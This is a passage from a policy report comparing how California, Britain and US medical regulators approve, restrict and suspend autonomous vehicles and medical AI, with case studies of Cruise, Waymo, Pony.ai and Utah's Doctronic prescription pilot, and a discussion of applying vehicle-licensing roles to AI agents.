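- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour;
- operate in a new geographic area;
- remove a restriction, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain;
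- add a make or model of vehicle;
- change the days or hours of operation.

The application costs $3,275 and requires an updated safety case. For an ordinary car, the company must also drive at least 25,000 more test miles. It can't put the change into service until the DMV approves it.

The list doesn't include new software versions or larger fleets. A company could retrain the part of its system that recognises pedestrians and install it on every car overnight without applying, as long as it made none of the seven changes. But it would have to apply and drive the extra miles before running its taxis until 2 a.m. instead of midnight. It could grow from 100 cars to 1,000 of the same model under the same permit, whereas the FAA's proposed drone rules would require a different kind of approval for more than 100 delivery drones.

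The DMV has a good reason to let companies change the software freely. If each correction had to wait for approval, cars would keep driving with known faults. The deployment rules require companies to update their software when necessary for safety, and to make it comply with new traffic laws by the day they take effect.

The drawback is that an update can introduce a fault. In 2025 cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, drove past stopped school buses. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases. The recall filing, NHTSA (2025), covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. One update seems to have introduced the defect and another to have removed it 11 weeks later. Under California's list, a company could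 install an update like the August one without the DMV examining it first.

The DMV's one backstop is its power to suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys autonomous functions that it did not disclose in its application. This would cover a software update that let cars drive on motorways without the DMV's knowledge, but not one that made them worse at something they were already allowed to do. Aircraft rules would cover more changes, because they classify a design change by its effect on safety.

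### Cruise and the all-or-nothing power

Until April 2026 the DMV could suspend or revoke a company's permit but could not order anything milder. The California State Assembly paper records the DMV using this power against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai.

Cruise was General Motors' driverless-taxi company. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger transport, allowed it to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could have suspended Cruise's permit, but that would have removed every driverless Cruise taxi from the streets, so the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. Mission Local (2023) reported that Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars in San Francisco by day and 150 by night, while the DMV reserved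 the right to suspend or revoke its permits. The cut was voluntary, but the risk of losing its permits gave Cruise a strong incentive to agree.

Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of dangerous situations its cars encounter, but the remaining cars handle such situations just as before because they run the same software.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

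Cruise met the DMV the next day and showed it video from the car's cameras. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It also suspended the driverless testing permit, even though the car in the collision had been operating under the deployment permit. In a companion order, the DMV reasoned that the car's behaviour raised concerns about the test cars too (California DMV, 2023). The DMV judged a whole fleet by one car, which was reasonable if the cars shared the software that caused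 the mistake.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirmed that Cruise could continue testing with safety drivers after the suspensions. Because there were three separate permits, the DMV could restrict Cruise without stopping all its testing, even though it could not limit any one permit.

The Assembly's paper calls this a revocation in one passage and a suspension in another. The DMV's order "suspended" the permit and came with a form for requesting reinstatement. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the DMV that it had corrected the problems before the permit could be reinstated. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a person in the car, and General Motors later ended the robotaxi business, so the suspension had much the same practical effect as a revocation.

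California's orders applied only on California's roads. On 26 October Cruise itself paused its whole driverless fleet, including cars in Texas. On 7 November it filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), explains that the software had misclassified the crash as a collision from the side. The system was designed to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay still after others, so the misclassification triggered the wrong response.

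The recall covered 950 driving systems, which Cruise counted from its software release records. Cruise estimated that all 950 had the defect. It had already installed a fix on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless ones before they returned to service.

NHTSA's recall concerned a defect that endangered pedestrians, and Cruise corrected it with new software. The DMV's permit also depended on whether the regulator could rely on what the company told it. The missing video had damaged that trust, and no update to the cars would restore it.

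### Pony.ai's recall of three cars

Two years earlier, the start-up Pony.ai had also lost its permission to test without a driver, after a much smaller accident. On 28 October 2021, one of its test cars turned right in Fremont, California, and hit a street sign on the central reservation, but nobody was hurt.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) traces the crash to a tiny rounding error in the car's calculations. The error caused a diagnostic check to wrongly register a fault in the car's estimate of its position and shut down the driving system. The car hit the sign less than two and a half seconds later. Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated every affected car by the next day.

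The authorities acted after the repair. California suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit in December, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In February 2022 NHTSA told the company that it believed the system had a safety defect and asked it to file a recall report, which the company did in March. The recall, the first of an automated driving system, covered three cars. Hope (2022) gives the fleet as ten in *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software*.

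NHTSA's recall covered only the three vehicles that used the defective software. California's suspension stopped all of the company's driverless testing in the state, whichever version a car was running. The recall makes sense if the rounding error was the whole problem, while the suspension makes sense if the crash also casts doubt on how the company tests its code. Testing should catch a fault that shuts down a moving car before the car reaches a public road.

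### Limits short of suspension

Since April 2026 the DMV has been able to order the kind of fleet cut that it had to request from Cruise. It can limit how many cars a company runs each day in an area. It can also shrink the area, bar driving on certain types of road or in certain weather, shorten the hours of operation, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. The rules allow other restrictions too, and the DMV mentioned limits on speed in its announcement.

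The DMV normally has to give a company with a deployment permit 30 days' written notice before acting. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that someone is substantially likely to be severely injured before investigators can finish their work. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

The right restriction on a fleet depends on the fault. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because the software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026). Halving the fleet would leave the same fault in the remaining cars. A ban on driving in heavy rain would remove most of the danger and let the service keep running on dry days.

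Limits on weather or area would have done little about the fault in Cruise's software, because a pedestrian can end up under a car on any street. A safety driver could at least have stopped the car from pulling away. A limit on fleet size is most useful when the harm depends on how many cars are in one place, as when they block a street or all need help from the same remote staff.

Local emergency officials can also briefly close an area, such as the streets around a fire, to a company's fleet by sending the company an electronic message. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The restriction applies to all of the company's cars in that area but no others, and the permit stays in force.

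### From one licence plate to the company's permit

Police can ticket a human driver who makes an illegal turn. A driverless car has nobody to ticket, so the 2026 rules created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under the regulations, officers issue these notices from 1 July 2026. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* also reports that date, but the Assembly's paper gives 1 January 2026.

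If an officer sees a driverless taxi make an illegal U-turn, the officer confirms that the car was driving itself, then writes a notice recording the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. An officer who stops the car puts the notice in the compartment that holds the registration and insurance papers, and can also hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company has 72 hours from receiving the notice to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the case for priority review because the car seemed dangerous.

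The DMV can then ask the company for video, sensor data and the version of the software the car was running. One car prompts the notice, but any restriction that follows will apply to the company's permit. This is sensible when the cars run the same software, since taking one off the road would leave the others able to make the same turn.

The Assembly's paper points out that the notice carries no set penalty and that police have no clear way to check whether a company has passed it on to the DMV. If an officer issues a notice without stopping the car, the regulations require the officer to send copies to both the DMV and the company. After a traffic stop, they leave it to the company to inform the DMV, even though the company has an interest in the DMV receiving fewer notices.

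The DMV will also need to account for mileage when it compares companies' notices. Suppose one company receives 40 notices while its cars drive 10 million miles, and another receives 10 over 500,000 miles. The larger company has four times as many notices, but the smaller one has five times as many per mile. Companies must report their cars' mileage, so the DMV can calculate these rates. It could also compare software versions. If 30 of the larger company's 40 notices came from cars running one release, the DMV would have good reason to suspect that release, and could ask the company to withdraw it before restricting the whole fleet.

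### The San Francisco blackout

A car-by-car record is less useful when all the cars have trouble at once. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the Assembly's paper. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that it take its cars off the streets.

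A dead traffic light can also confuse human drivers, but drivers differ, and most find a way through. Waymo's cars shared the same software and met the same unusual conditions on the same evening. Normally, a remote worker could help the occasional car that got stuck at a broken light, but during the blackout many requests arrived at once, as in the pharmacy example. Waymo has since updated the cars to handle blacked-out signals better.

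In this kind of failure, a larger fleet takes longer to clear. If remote staff can clear 100 stuck cars an hour, they need eight hours to clear a fleet of 800 that stops all at once, and four hours to clear a fleet of 400. A company's record on ordinary days would not show this difference, so the DMV would have to ask in advance how many cars the staff could handle at once. It could ask for this in the safety case, which must describe how the company provides remote assistance.

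California has also tightened the rules on emergency calls. Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless cars have had to certify that remote staff who understand the car's situation will answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. A company that staffs the line for an average day will probably miss that limit in a blackout.

The 2026 rules also require companies to report "immobilisations", when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. Companies testing without a driver report monthly, and those with deployment permits report quarterly. For each case, they must state whether several of their cars were immobilised at the same time, blocking a lane within 50 metres of one another, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks.

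This duty will reveal a cluster of cars at one junction, but it could miss the pattern in a city-wide blackout. Twenty cars stuck at 20 junctions, each more than 50 metres from the next, would appear as 20 separate immobilisations. A car that waited ten minutes at a dead traffic light and then drove on by itself would not count as immobilised, so the 1,593 stops in San Francisco might have produced far fewer reports. The DMV can still find the larger pattern because each report includes a time and precise coordinates. A more direct rule would require companies to report whenever more than a certain share of their fleet stopped within the same hour, wherever the cars were.

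### Three authorities over the same car

The DMV, the Public Utilities Commission and NHTSA all regulate driverless taxis in San Francisco. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two state agencies' jurisdiction as overlapping, and the city had asked the Commission to impose its own safety requirements before letting the taxis expand. The 2026 rules did not change the Commission's requirements.

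| Authority | What it acts on | Who answers | What needs fresh approval | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMV | A company's driving system in stated conditions | The manufacturer | Any of the seven listed changes | All driverless operation under the permit, or part of it |
| Public Utilities Commission | A company's paid passenger service | The company offering the rides | Expansion of the service, as with Cruise in August 2023 | Paid rides |
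| NHTSA | Every vehicle or driving system with a given defect | The manufacturer | Nothing, because NHTSA does not license the system | Use of the defective version, once the company replaces it |

If the DMV suspends a deployment permit, the paid rides stop too, because the cars can no longer drive themselves on public roads outside testing. If the Commission withdraws its permission, the taxi business has to stop, but the cars could still drive themselves with no paying passengers, or perhaps deliver parcels.

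NHTSA's recalls apply nationwide, regardless of either permit. On 12 June 2026 Waymo reported a recall of a potential total of 3,871 of its fifth-generation driving systems (NHTSA, 2026), because the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving. The recall covers any car with the affected software, whatever city it operates in and whether or not it has ever passed a construction zone. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a garage. Waymo can update its whole fleet with new software, so "recall" here means a formal record of a defect and its correction more than a return of the cars.

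Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can immediately suspend a company's deployment permit if its driving system is under an open federal (NHTSA) recall, but only for the vehicles the recall covers. Cars with a corrected version could keep operating, as unaffected A320s did.

There may often be little time to use this power. Waymo had corrected all 3,067 cars in the school-bus recall by 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before NHTSA announced the recall on 11 December. The power will matter more when a company has found a defect but has no correction ready. It will also matter when some private owners of driverless cars are slow to update them. California already requires manufacturers to keep such cars from driving themselves until they have the latest safety updates.

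## Britain's separate approvals for self-driving vehicles, their makers and their operators

California gives one permit to the manufacturer, which is responsible for the driving software, the cars and the staff who look after them. Britain plans to split those duties under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which provides for an authorisation covering the vehicle, a named company that must keep the vehicle fit to drive itself, a licensed operator that oversees journeys with nobody in charge on board, and a permit for carrying passengers. A self-driving car will also need type approval, as any new car model does.

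### Type approval and the self-driving test

Type approval certifies that a vehicle meets technical standards for safety, security and environmental performance before anyone sells or registers it in Great Britain. It normally covers a design, as an American aircraft's type certificate does, although vehicles built in very small numbers can get individual approval. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, treats type approval and authorisation as separate processes, but the Vehicle Certification Agency will run both.

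A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving would extend type approval to the vehicle's manufacturer. Examiners would assess the manufacturer's test methods, its safety case and its system for managing risks. In its consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport expects the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

A car may drive itself only if the Secretary of State for Transport authorises it after finding that it passes the "self-driving test". Type approval is not enough. To pass, the vehicle must be designed or adapted so that one of its features lets it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. The Act counts travel as autonomous only if equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately, so a car whose driver has to watch the road fails the test.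 "Equipment" includes software and any outside electronics that interact with the vehicle, so the test also covers a remote server that helps the car drive.

In Britain, an authorisation can cover either specific vehicles or every vehicle of a described type, whereas the FAA approves an aircraft design and then each aircraft. If the Secretary of State authorises a type, its description must be precise enough for the safety assessment to apply equally to every vehicle that fits it.

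The authorisation must also name each self-driving feature, state how it switches on and off, and list the places and conditions in which the vehicle passes the test. One car might have a motorway feature that needs a "user-in-charge" (a person on board who can take over) and a low-speed feature for town centres that does not need one. While the motorway feature is on, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If the car asks them to take over, the immunity normally ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out.

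### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. The Act does not require this to be the carmaker, so the company that wrote the driving software could take the role. The entity has general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing. The Department for Transport takes good financial standing to include having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, so a sound car could lose its authorisation because its entity had gone bankrupt.

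The Act counts anything a self-driving car does as a traffic infraction if it would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge with a human in control. The regulator can fine the entity, or order it to prevent similar infractions or compensate other road users. California's notice of noncompliance, by contrast, carries no set penalty.

The Act also makes it a crime to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information that the rules require. An individual can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate and complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the offence are guilty too. A company that showed a regulator an incomplete crash video, as Cruise did, could face prosecution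 as well as the loss of its approval.

### The operator that looks after the journeys

The Act lets ministers set up a licence for operators of journeys with no user in charge. A licensed operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* adds keeping the vehicle roadworthy to the operator's tasks. The operator could pay a garage to do the maintenance but would remain legally responsible.

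Operators may also have remote staff who help when a car cannot interpret a situation, for instance by identifying an object in the road. The Department for Transport says this help should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. It has asked for evidence on how many vehicles one assistant should be allowed to support at once. This limit matters because many cars may need help at the same time, as they did during the San Francisco blackout.

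One company can be both the self-driving entity and the operator, and the government has promised an integrated scheme for such companies. Even then, the regulator could restrict the company's operations without withdrawing approval from its vehicles, which other operators might also be using.

### Suspension, changes and the register

The Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the self-driving entity agrees. The Act also allows this without agreement on three main grounds: a breach of an authorisation requirement, a traffic infraction by the vehicle, or the vehicle's failure to pass the self-driving test in all the places and conditions listed. While officials investigate a suspected ground, the Secretary of State can suspend or temporarily vary the authorisation but cannot yet withdraw it.

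A single infraction is enough to put an authorisation at risk. If the authorisation covers a type of vehicle, one car's illegal turn could apparently affect every car of that type. But the Department for Transport intends the regulator to try advice and warnings first and to consider how much harm the car did or might do.

A suspension normally takes effect when the regulator issues notice to the company, which may happen while cars are on the road. Someone using a self-driving feature at that moment might not know that it had lost its authorisation. The Act preserves the immunity of a user-in-charge who could not reasonably have known.

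A public register will list every authorisation and the company responsible for it. An authorisation takes effect only when the Secretary of State enters it there, and the Secretary of State must record any later variation, suspension or withdrawal as soon as possible.

The government's call for evidence leaves undecided which software updates will need fresh authorisation. The Act offers some guidance, because the assessment of a type must apply equally to every vehicle in it. If an update changes the driving so much that the old assessment no longer holds, the updated cars arguably belong to a different type. That would be closer to the FAA's rules on design changes than to California's list, which leaves out software. The rule is clearer for a company that wants to add motorways to its authorised roads, since the Secretary of State can vary an authorisation only if the varied version could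 be granted as a new one.

### What is in force in late 2026

No vehicle can be authorised until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement. The government published a draft in June 2026. According to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contains ten principles and comments close on 9 September. The full system, including authorisation, should follow in the second half of 2027.

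The draft would require self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted an even higher standard. The Department for Transport replies that nobody has defined a measurable one, and that requiring more than the planned UN regulation would delay the safety benefits.

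The government will apply the principles when it authorises vehicles, and each year when it reviews how authorised vehicles perform across Great Britain. The review could reveal a problem that no single company's record would show.

The government brought passenger permits forward so that companies could run pilots before the rest of the system was ready. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* dates the start to 15 May 2026. A permit covers a passenger service, whose vehicles may still be on trial. Permits can last up to five years, but the Department for Transport plans to limit the first ones to about 12 to 18 months, according to its *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026).

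Every taxi-licensing authority in the area must consent to a permit for a service that resembles a taxi, according to the UK Government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). In London, that authority is Transport for London. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee wants Transport for London to grant the permits itself, just as it already licenses ordinary taxis. Under the draft permit regulations, a local authority can comment when the government proposes to suspend a permit, but it can't suspend one.

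Companies have been slow to use the scheme. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September, but with a licensed driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars run under ordinary private-hire licences, which make the driver legally responsible for the journey. At that point, no company had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

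| Approval | What it covers | Who answers | What stops on withdrawal | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type approval | A vehicle design | The manufacturer | New sales of that design | In force, but still being adapted to self-driving |
| Authorisation | A vehicle or type, with named features and conditions | The self-driving entity | Self-driving by every vehicle covered | Not yet available |
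| Operator licence | A company's oversight and upkeep of vehicles | The operator | Its journeys with no user in charge | Not yet available |
| Passenger permit | A passenger service in stated areas | The permit holder | That service | Available since 15 May |

### A software defect and a neglected depot

Suppose Britain's full approval system is in force and a software company is the self-driving entity for one type of driverless taxi. Operators in Leeds, Bristol and Manchester each run 100 of these taxis.

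An update then makes the cars misread temporary traffic lights after dark. The regulator should act on the authorisation, because all 300 cars have the fault. Suspending it would stop every car from driving itself. Varying it to exclude night driving would let all three operators keep running by day. The operators would keep their licences in either case, and could use another authorised type of car in the meantime.

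Now suppose the software is sound, but the Bristol depot stops cleaning and realigning the cameras, and its cars start running red lights. The regulator should act on the Bristol operator's licence. Suspending it would stop 100 cars and leave the 200 in Leeds and Manchester running. If the licensing regulations allow it, the regulator could instead require the operator to have each car inspected before it goes back on the road.

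The two companies' responsibilities overlap. A car with misaligned cameras may well fail the self-driving test, and the software company is responsible for keeping it up to that standard. The Act protects the software company from orders and fines over an infraction only if the operator's breach of its licensing duties "wholly caused" it. If the car should have detected the blurred picture and stayed parked, the software company is partly at fault. The protection doesn't cover suspension of the authorisation, because an infraction is a ground for suspension whatever caused it. The regulator could therefore lawfully stop all 300 cars because of one bad depot, although that would be hard to justify once it knew the cause.

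The regulator may not know at first whether the shared software or the operator is at fault. Suppose officials find six cases of cars running red lights, all in Bristol. If the three fleets drive similar distances and the software were equally likely to fail in each city, the chance of all six happening in one city would be (1/3)^5, or 1 in 243. That strongly suggests a local cause, but it could be an unusual junction rather than the depot. The regulator would need to check the cameras before blaming the operator.

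Today the regulator could act only through the permits. If each operator held its own, the regulator would have to act on three permits to address a software defect. The draft of the UK Government's *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists similar infractions by several vehicles, serious safety concerns and unroadworthy vehicles among the grounds for suspension. In urgent cases the government can suspend a permit first and hear objections afterwards. The Department for Transport said that the final version would change only the rules on sharing data. These powers would be adequate for dealing with the Bristol depot, but they give the regulator no direct authority over a software company that has no permit.

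### Applying the Act's roles to AI agents

The European think tank Interface published the policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. The brief borrows the Act's principle that responsibility should follow control and uses it to consider who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. It sorts agents into five levels, from those that do narrow tasks under close supervision to those that decide and act with little human involvement. Liability would rest mainly with the user at the lower levels and move towards the developer at the higher ones.

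The brief borrows less from the Act's licensing system. It divides everyone involved into "developers" and "users", with no separate operator. It acknowledges that no authorisation scheme for agents exists, but asks whether the most autonomous agents should need authorisation for high-risk or open-ended work. It also warns against shielding users completely, because people might then deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. Interface would expect users to take more care in choosing an agent because they can't rely on government approval of it, as a user-in-charge can with a car under the Act.

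The Act's roles could still help a regulator that wanted to license agents, though some carry over better than others. An agent has no body or number plate, so it has no obvious counterpart to the vehicle. The Act's idea of a named feature is more useful. A regulator could authorise the freight broker's agent to book lorries from listed firms for up to £2,000 each without supervision, and separately authorise it to pay invoices if an employee approves each payment. Each authorisation would have its own limits and its own rule about human involvement, as the car's features do. The regulator could then suspend the unsupervised bookings and let the payments continue.

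Handing control back to a person should often be easier for an agent than for a car. A UN rule for automated lane-keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car must bring itself to a safe stop. An agent waiting for approval can usually pause for hours, unless the job is dangerous to leave half done, such as cancelling one lorry before booking its replacement.

The agent's maker is harder to identify. One company can submit a whole car for authorisation and update its software for years. The broker's agent, however, combines a developer's model, another firm's software for using tools, and the broker's own instructions, and each company can change its part without asking the others. Interface would often hold the upstream companies jointly responsible, which helps an injured person who can't tell which was at fault. But a regulator needs one company it can tell to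 fix the agent.

The Act forbids self-driving unless a suitable company takes on that duty, and a law on agents could set the same condition. For the broker's agent, the natural candidate for the duty is whoever controls the final configuration. If that is the broker, it would need a contract requiring the developer to give notice of model changes and help correct faults. If the broker ran downloaded weights on its own computers, it might have to correct faults without the developer's help.

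The operator has the clearest counterpart, because the broker can monitor its agents, stop them and deal with complaints, much as a taxi operator looks after its cars. Out-of-date information, such as a pharmacy's old list of drug interactions, is the equivalent of neglected cameras. A person who runs an agent at home is more like the private owner of a driverless car. The Department for Transport suggests that a licensed operator might handle breakdowns for such owners, who would stay responsible for insurance and roadworthiness. Similarly, an agent's supplier could watch for malfunctions while the user kept control of passwords and spending limits.

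In the example of the three taxi operators, one authorisation covered all the taxis because they were of one type. But three businesses that build agents on the same model would probably have three configurations and need three authorisations. If the model had a defect, the regulator would have to find and suspend each one. The same problem could arise with cars if two manufacturers put the same driving software into different vehicles. The Act requires the public register to name the self-driving entity but not its software supplier, although the government has asked what else the register should record. For agents, the register would need to list the model and its version so that a regulator could find every approved deployment that shared a fault.

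## Medical AI as an approved product or a licensed service

The United States regulates medical products separately from the people who practise medicine, much as Britain plans to approve self-driving vehicles separately from the companies that run them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, clears or approves medical devices, including software, while each state licenses the doctors who practise there. Software that looks for tumours on a scan fits the device rules fairly well, but software that questions a patient and then renews a prescription does work that the law has reserved for licensed people.

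### Devices, doctors and agreed updates

The FDA reviews a device for a stated purpose, its "intended use". It has authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, about 96% of them through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker holds the clearance, and every hospital that buys the software relies on that same clearance. If a version proves dangerous, the maker normally recalls it from every hospital, and the FDA can order a recall if the maker refuses.

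A state medical board licenses doctors individually, and each needs a medical degree, supervised training and passes in national exams. The licence covers medicine broadly, and nobody else can use it. Each hospital then decides which procedures the doctor may perform there, and can withdraw that permission itself. If the board suspends the licence, the doctor must stop practising in that state, but colleagues can continue.

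Doctors can learn a new technique without asking their licensing board, but device makers often need the FDA's permission to change their software. The maker of a 510(k) device must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the device's intended use. Retraining an AI model can easily affect safety, so in December 2022 Congress let makers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes each change it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release it, and assesses the benefits and risks.

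Suppose a company sells software that flags possible lung tumours. Its plan lets it retrain the software on images from new makes of scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 92% of the tumours in a test set and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients. The company can release a version that finds 94% and wrongly flags 8% to every hospital without a new application. The plan doesn't cover a version that finds 95% but wrongly flags 14%. It also doesn't cover looking for breast tumours, however well the software performs, because that would be a new intended use.

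A change control plan is stricter than California's driverless-car permits, which require no such test of new software. But the plan works only if the maker can list the likely changes and measure their effects.

*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises why general-purpose models fit device rules badly. Nobody can list in advance every use of a model that reads scans, suggests doses and counsels patients. Fine-tuning or a new usage policy may change its behaviour. The rules also assume a single manufacturer, but several companies may have built parts of the model. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model as of April 2026.

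### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The company Doctronic runs a chatbot that answers health questions and, since January 2026, has handled prescription renewals for people in Utah. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* page of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the office can temporarily adjust how a rule applies to one AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

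The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, all three parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. Doctronic holds the permission and can't transfer it without the Office's written consent. Formally, the state has promised not to enforce certain laws, and the agreement expressly disclaims any endorsement or approval of the technology. The Division will not treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a doctor who is merely the named prescriber on a renewal and relied on the AI. Once doctors stop checking renewals in advance, the named prescriber may therefore not have seen the request.

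The permission covers 192 medicines, including common drugs for blood pressure, depression, diabetes and contraception. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It sends a straightforward renewal to the pharmacy and refers anything doubtful to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

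Human review decreases in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

If 250 patients had no serious errors, the rule of three would show only that such errors probably affect fewer than one patient in about 83. The list has 192 medicines, so 250 patients average little more than one per medicine, and popular drugs will account for most of them. The agreement lists rates to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase.

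Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how many of those a doctor reviewed and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns of, and supply a random sample of cases with patients' details removed.

In May, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. So in about two of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor would have approved on the information the AI had gathered. In phase two, such patients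 would receive their medicine before any doctor had reviewed the request.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in nearly a third of them. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has begun an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had earlier reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that there had been no serious safety incidents after about three months, although outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit.

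Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, which would make it less cautious than the version the doctors had been reviewing. Doctronic needs written consent to change the agreed procedures or add a medicine, but the agreement has no rule about new versions of the model. Fierce Healthcare also reported that doctors would sample only 10% of cases in phase two, although the signed agreement requires them to review every one.

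Doctronic is responsible for running the service, and the agreement preserves patients' right to sue. However, the company's terms of service included a clause under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to both in its *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) and proposed deleting the clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

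The same memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding before renewing certain blood thinners, and patients would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The Office also wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, but would not have required either.

Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic would then lose its protection, and the Division could treat further AI renewals as unlicensed practice. The company's general health chatbot and its $39 video appointments with doctors fall outside the agreement, so they could continue. The initial term was 12 months and could be extended once, by up to another 12.

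The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which oversees the state's doctors, has only an advisory role. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension and complaining that they had learned of it only once it was running (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, which will no longer be the case in phase two (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

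### Licensing AI as a practitioner

Utah made a temporary exception for one company. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) propose a permanent system modelled on the licensing of clinicians, particularly physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose supervision varies with the task.

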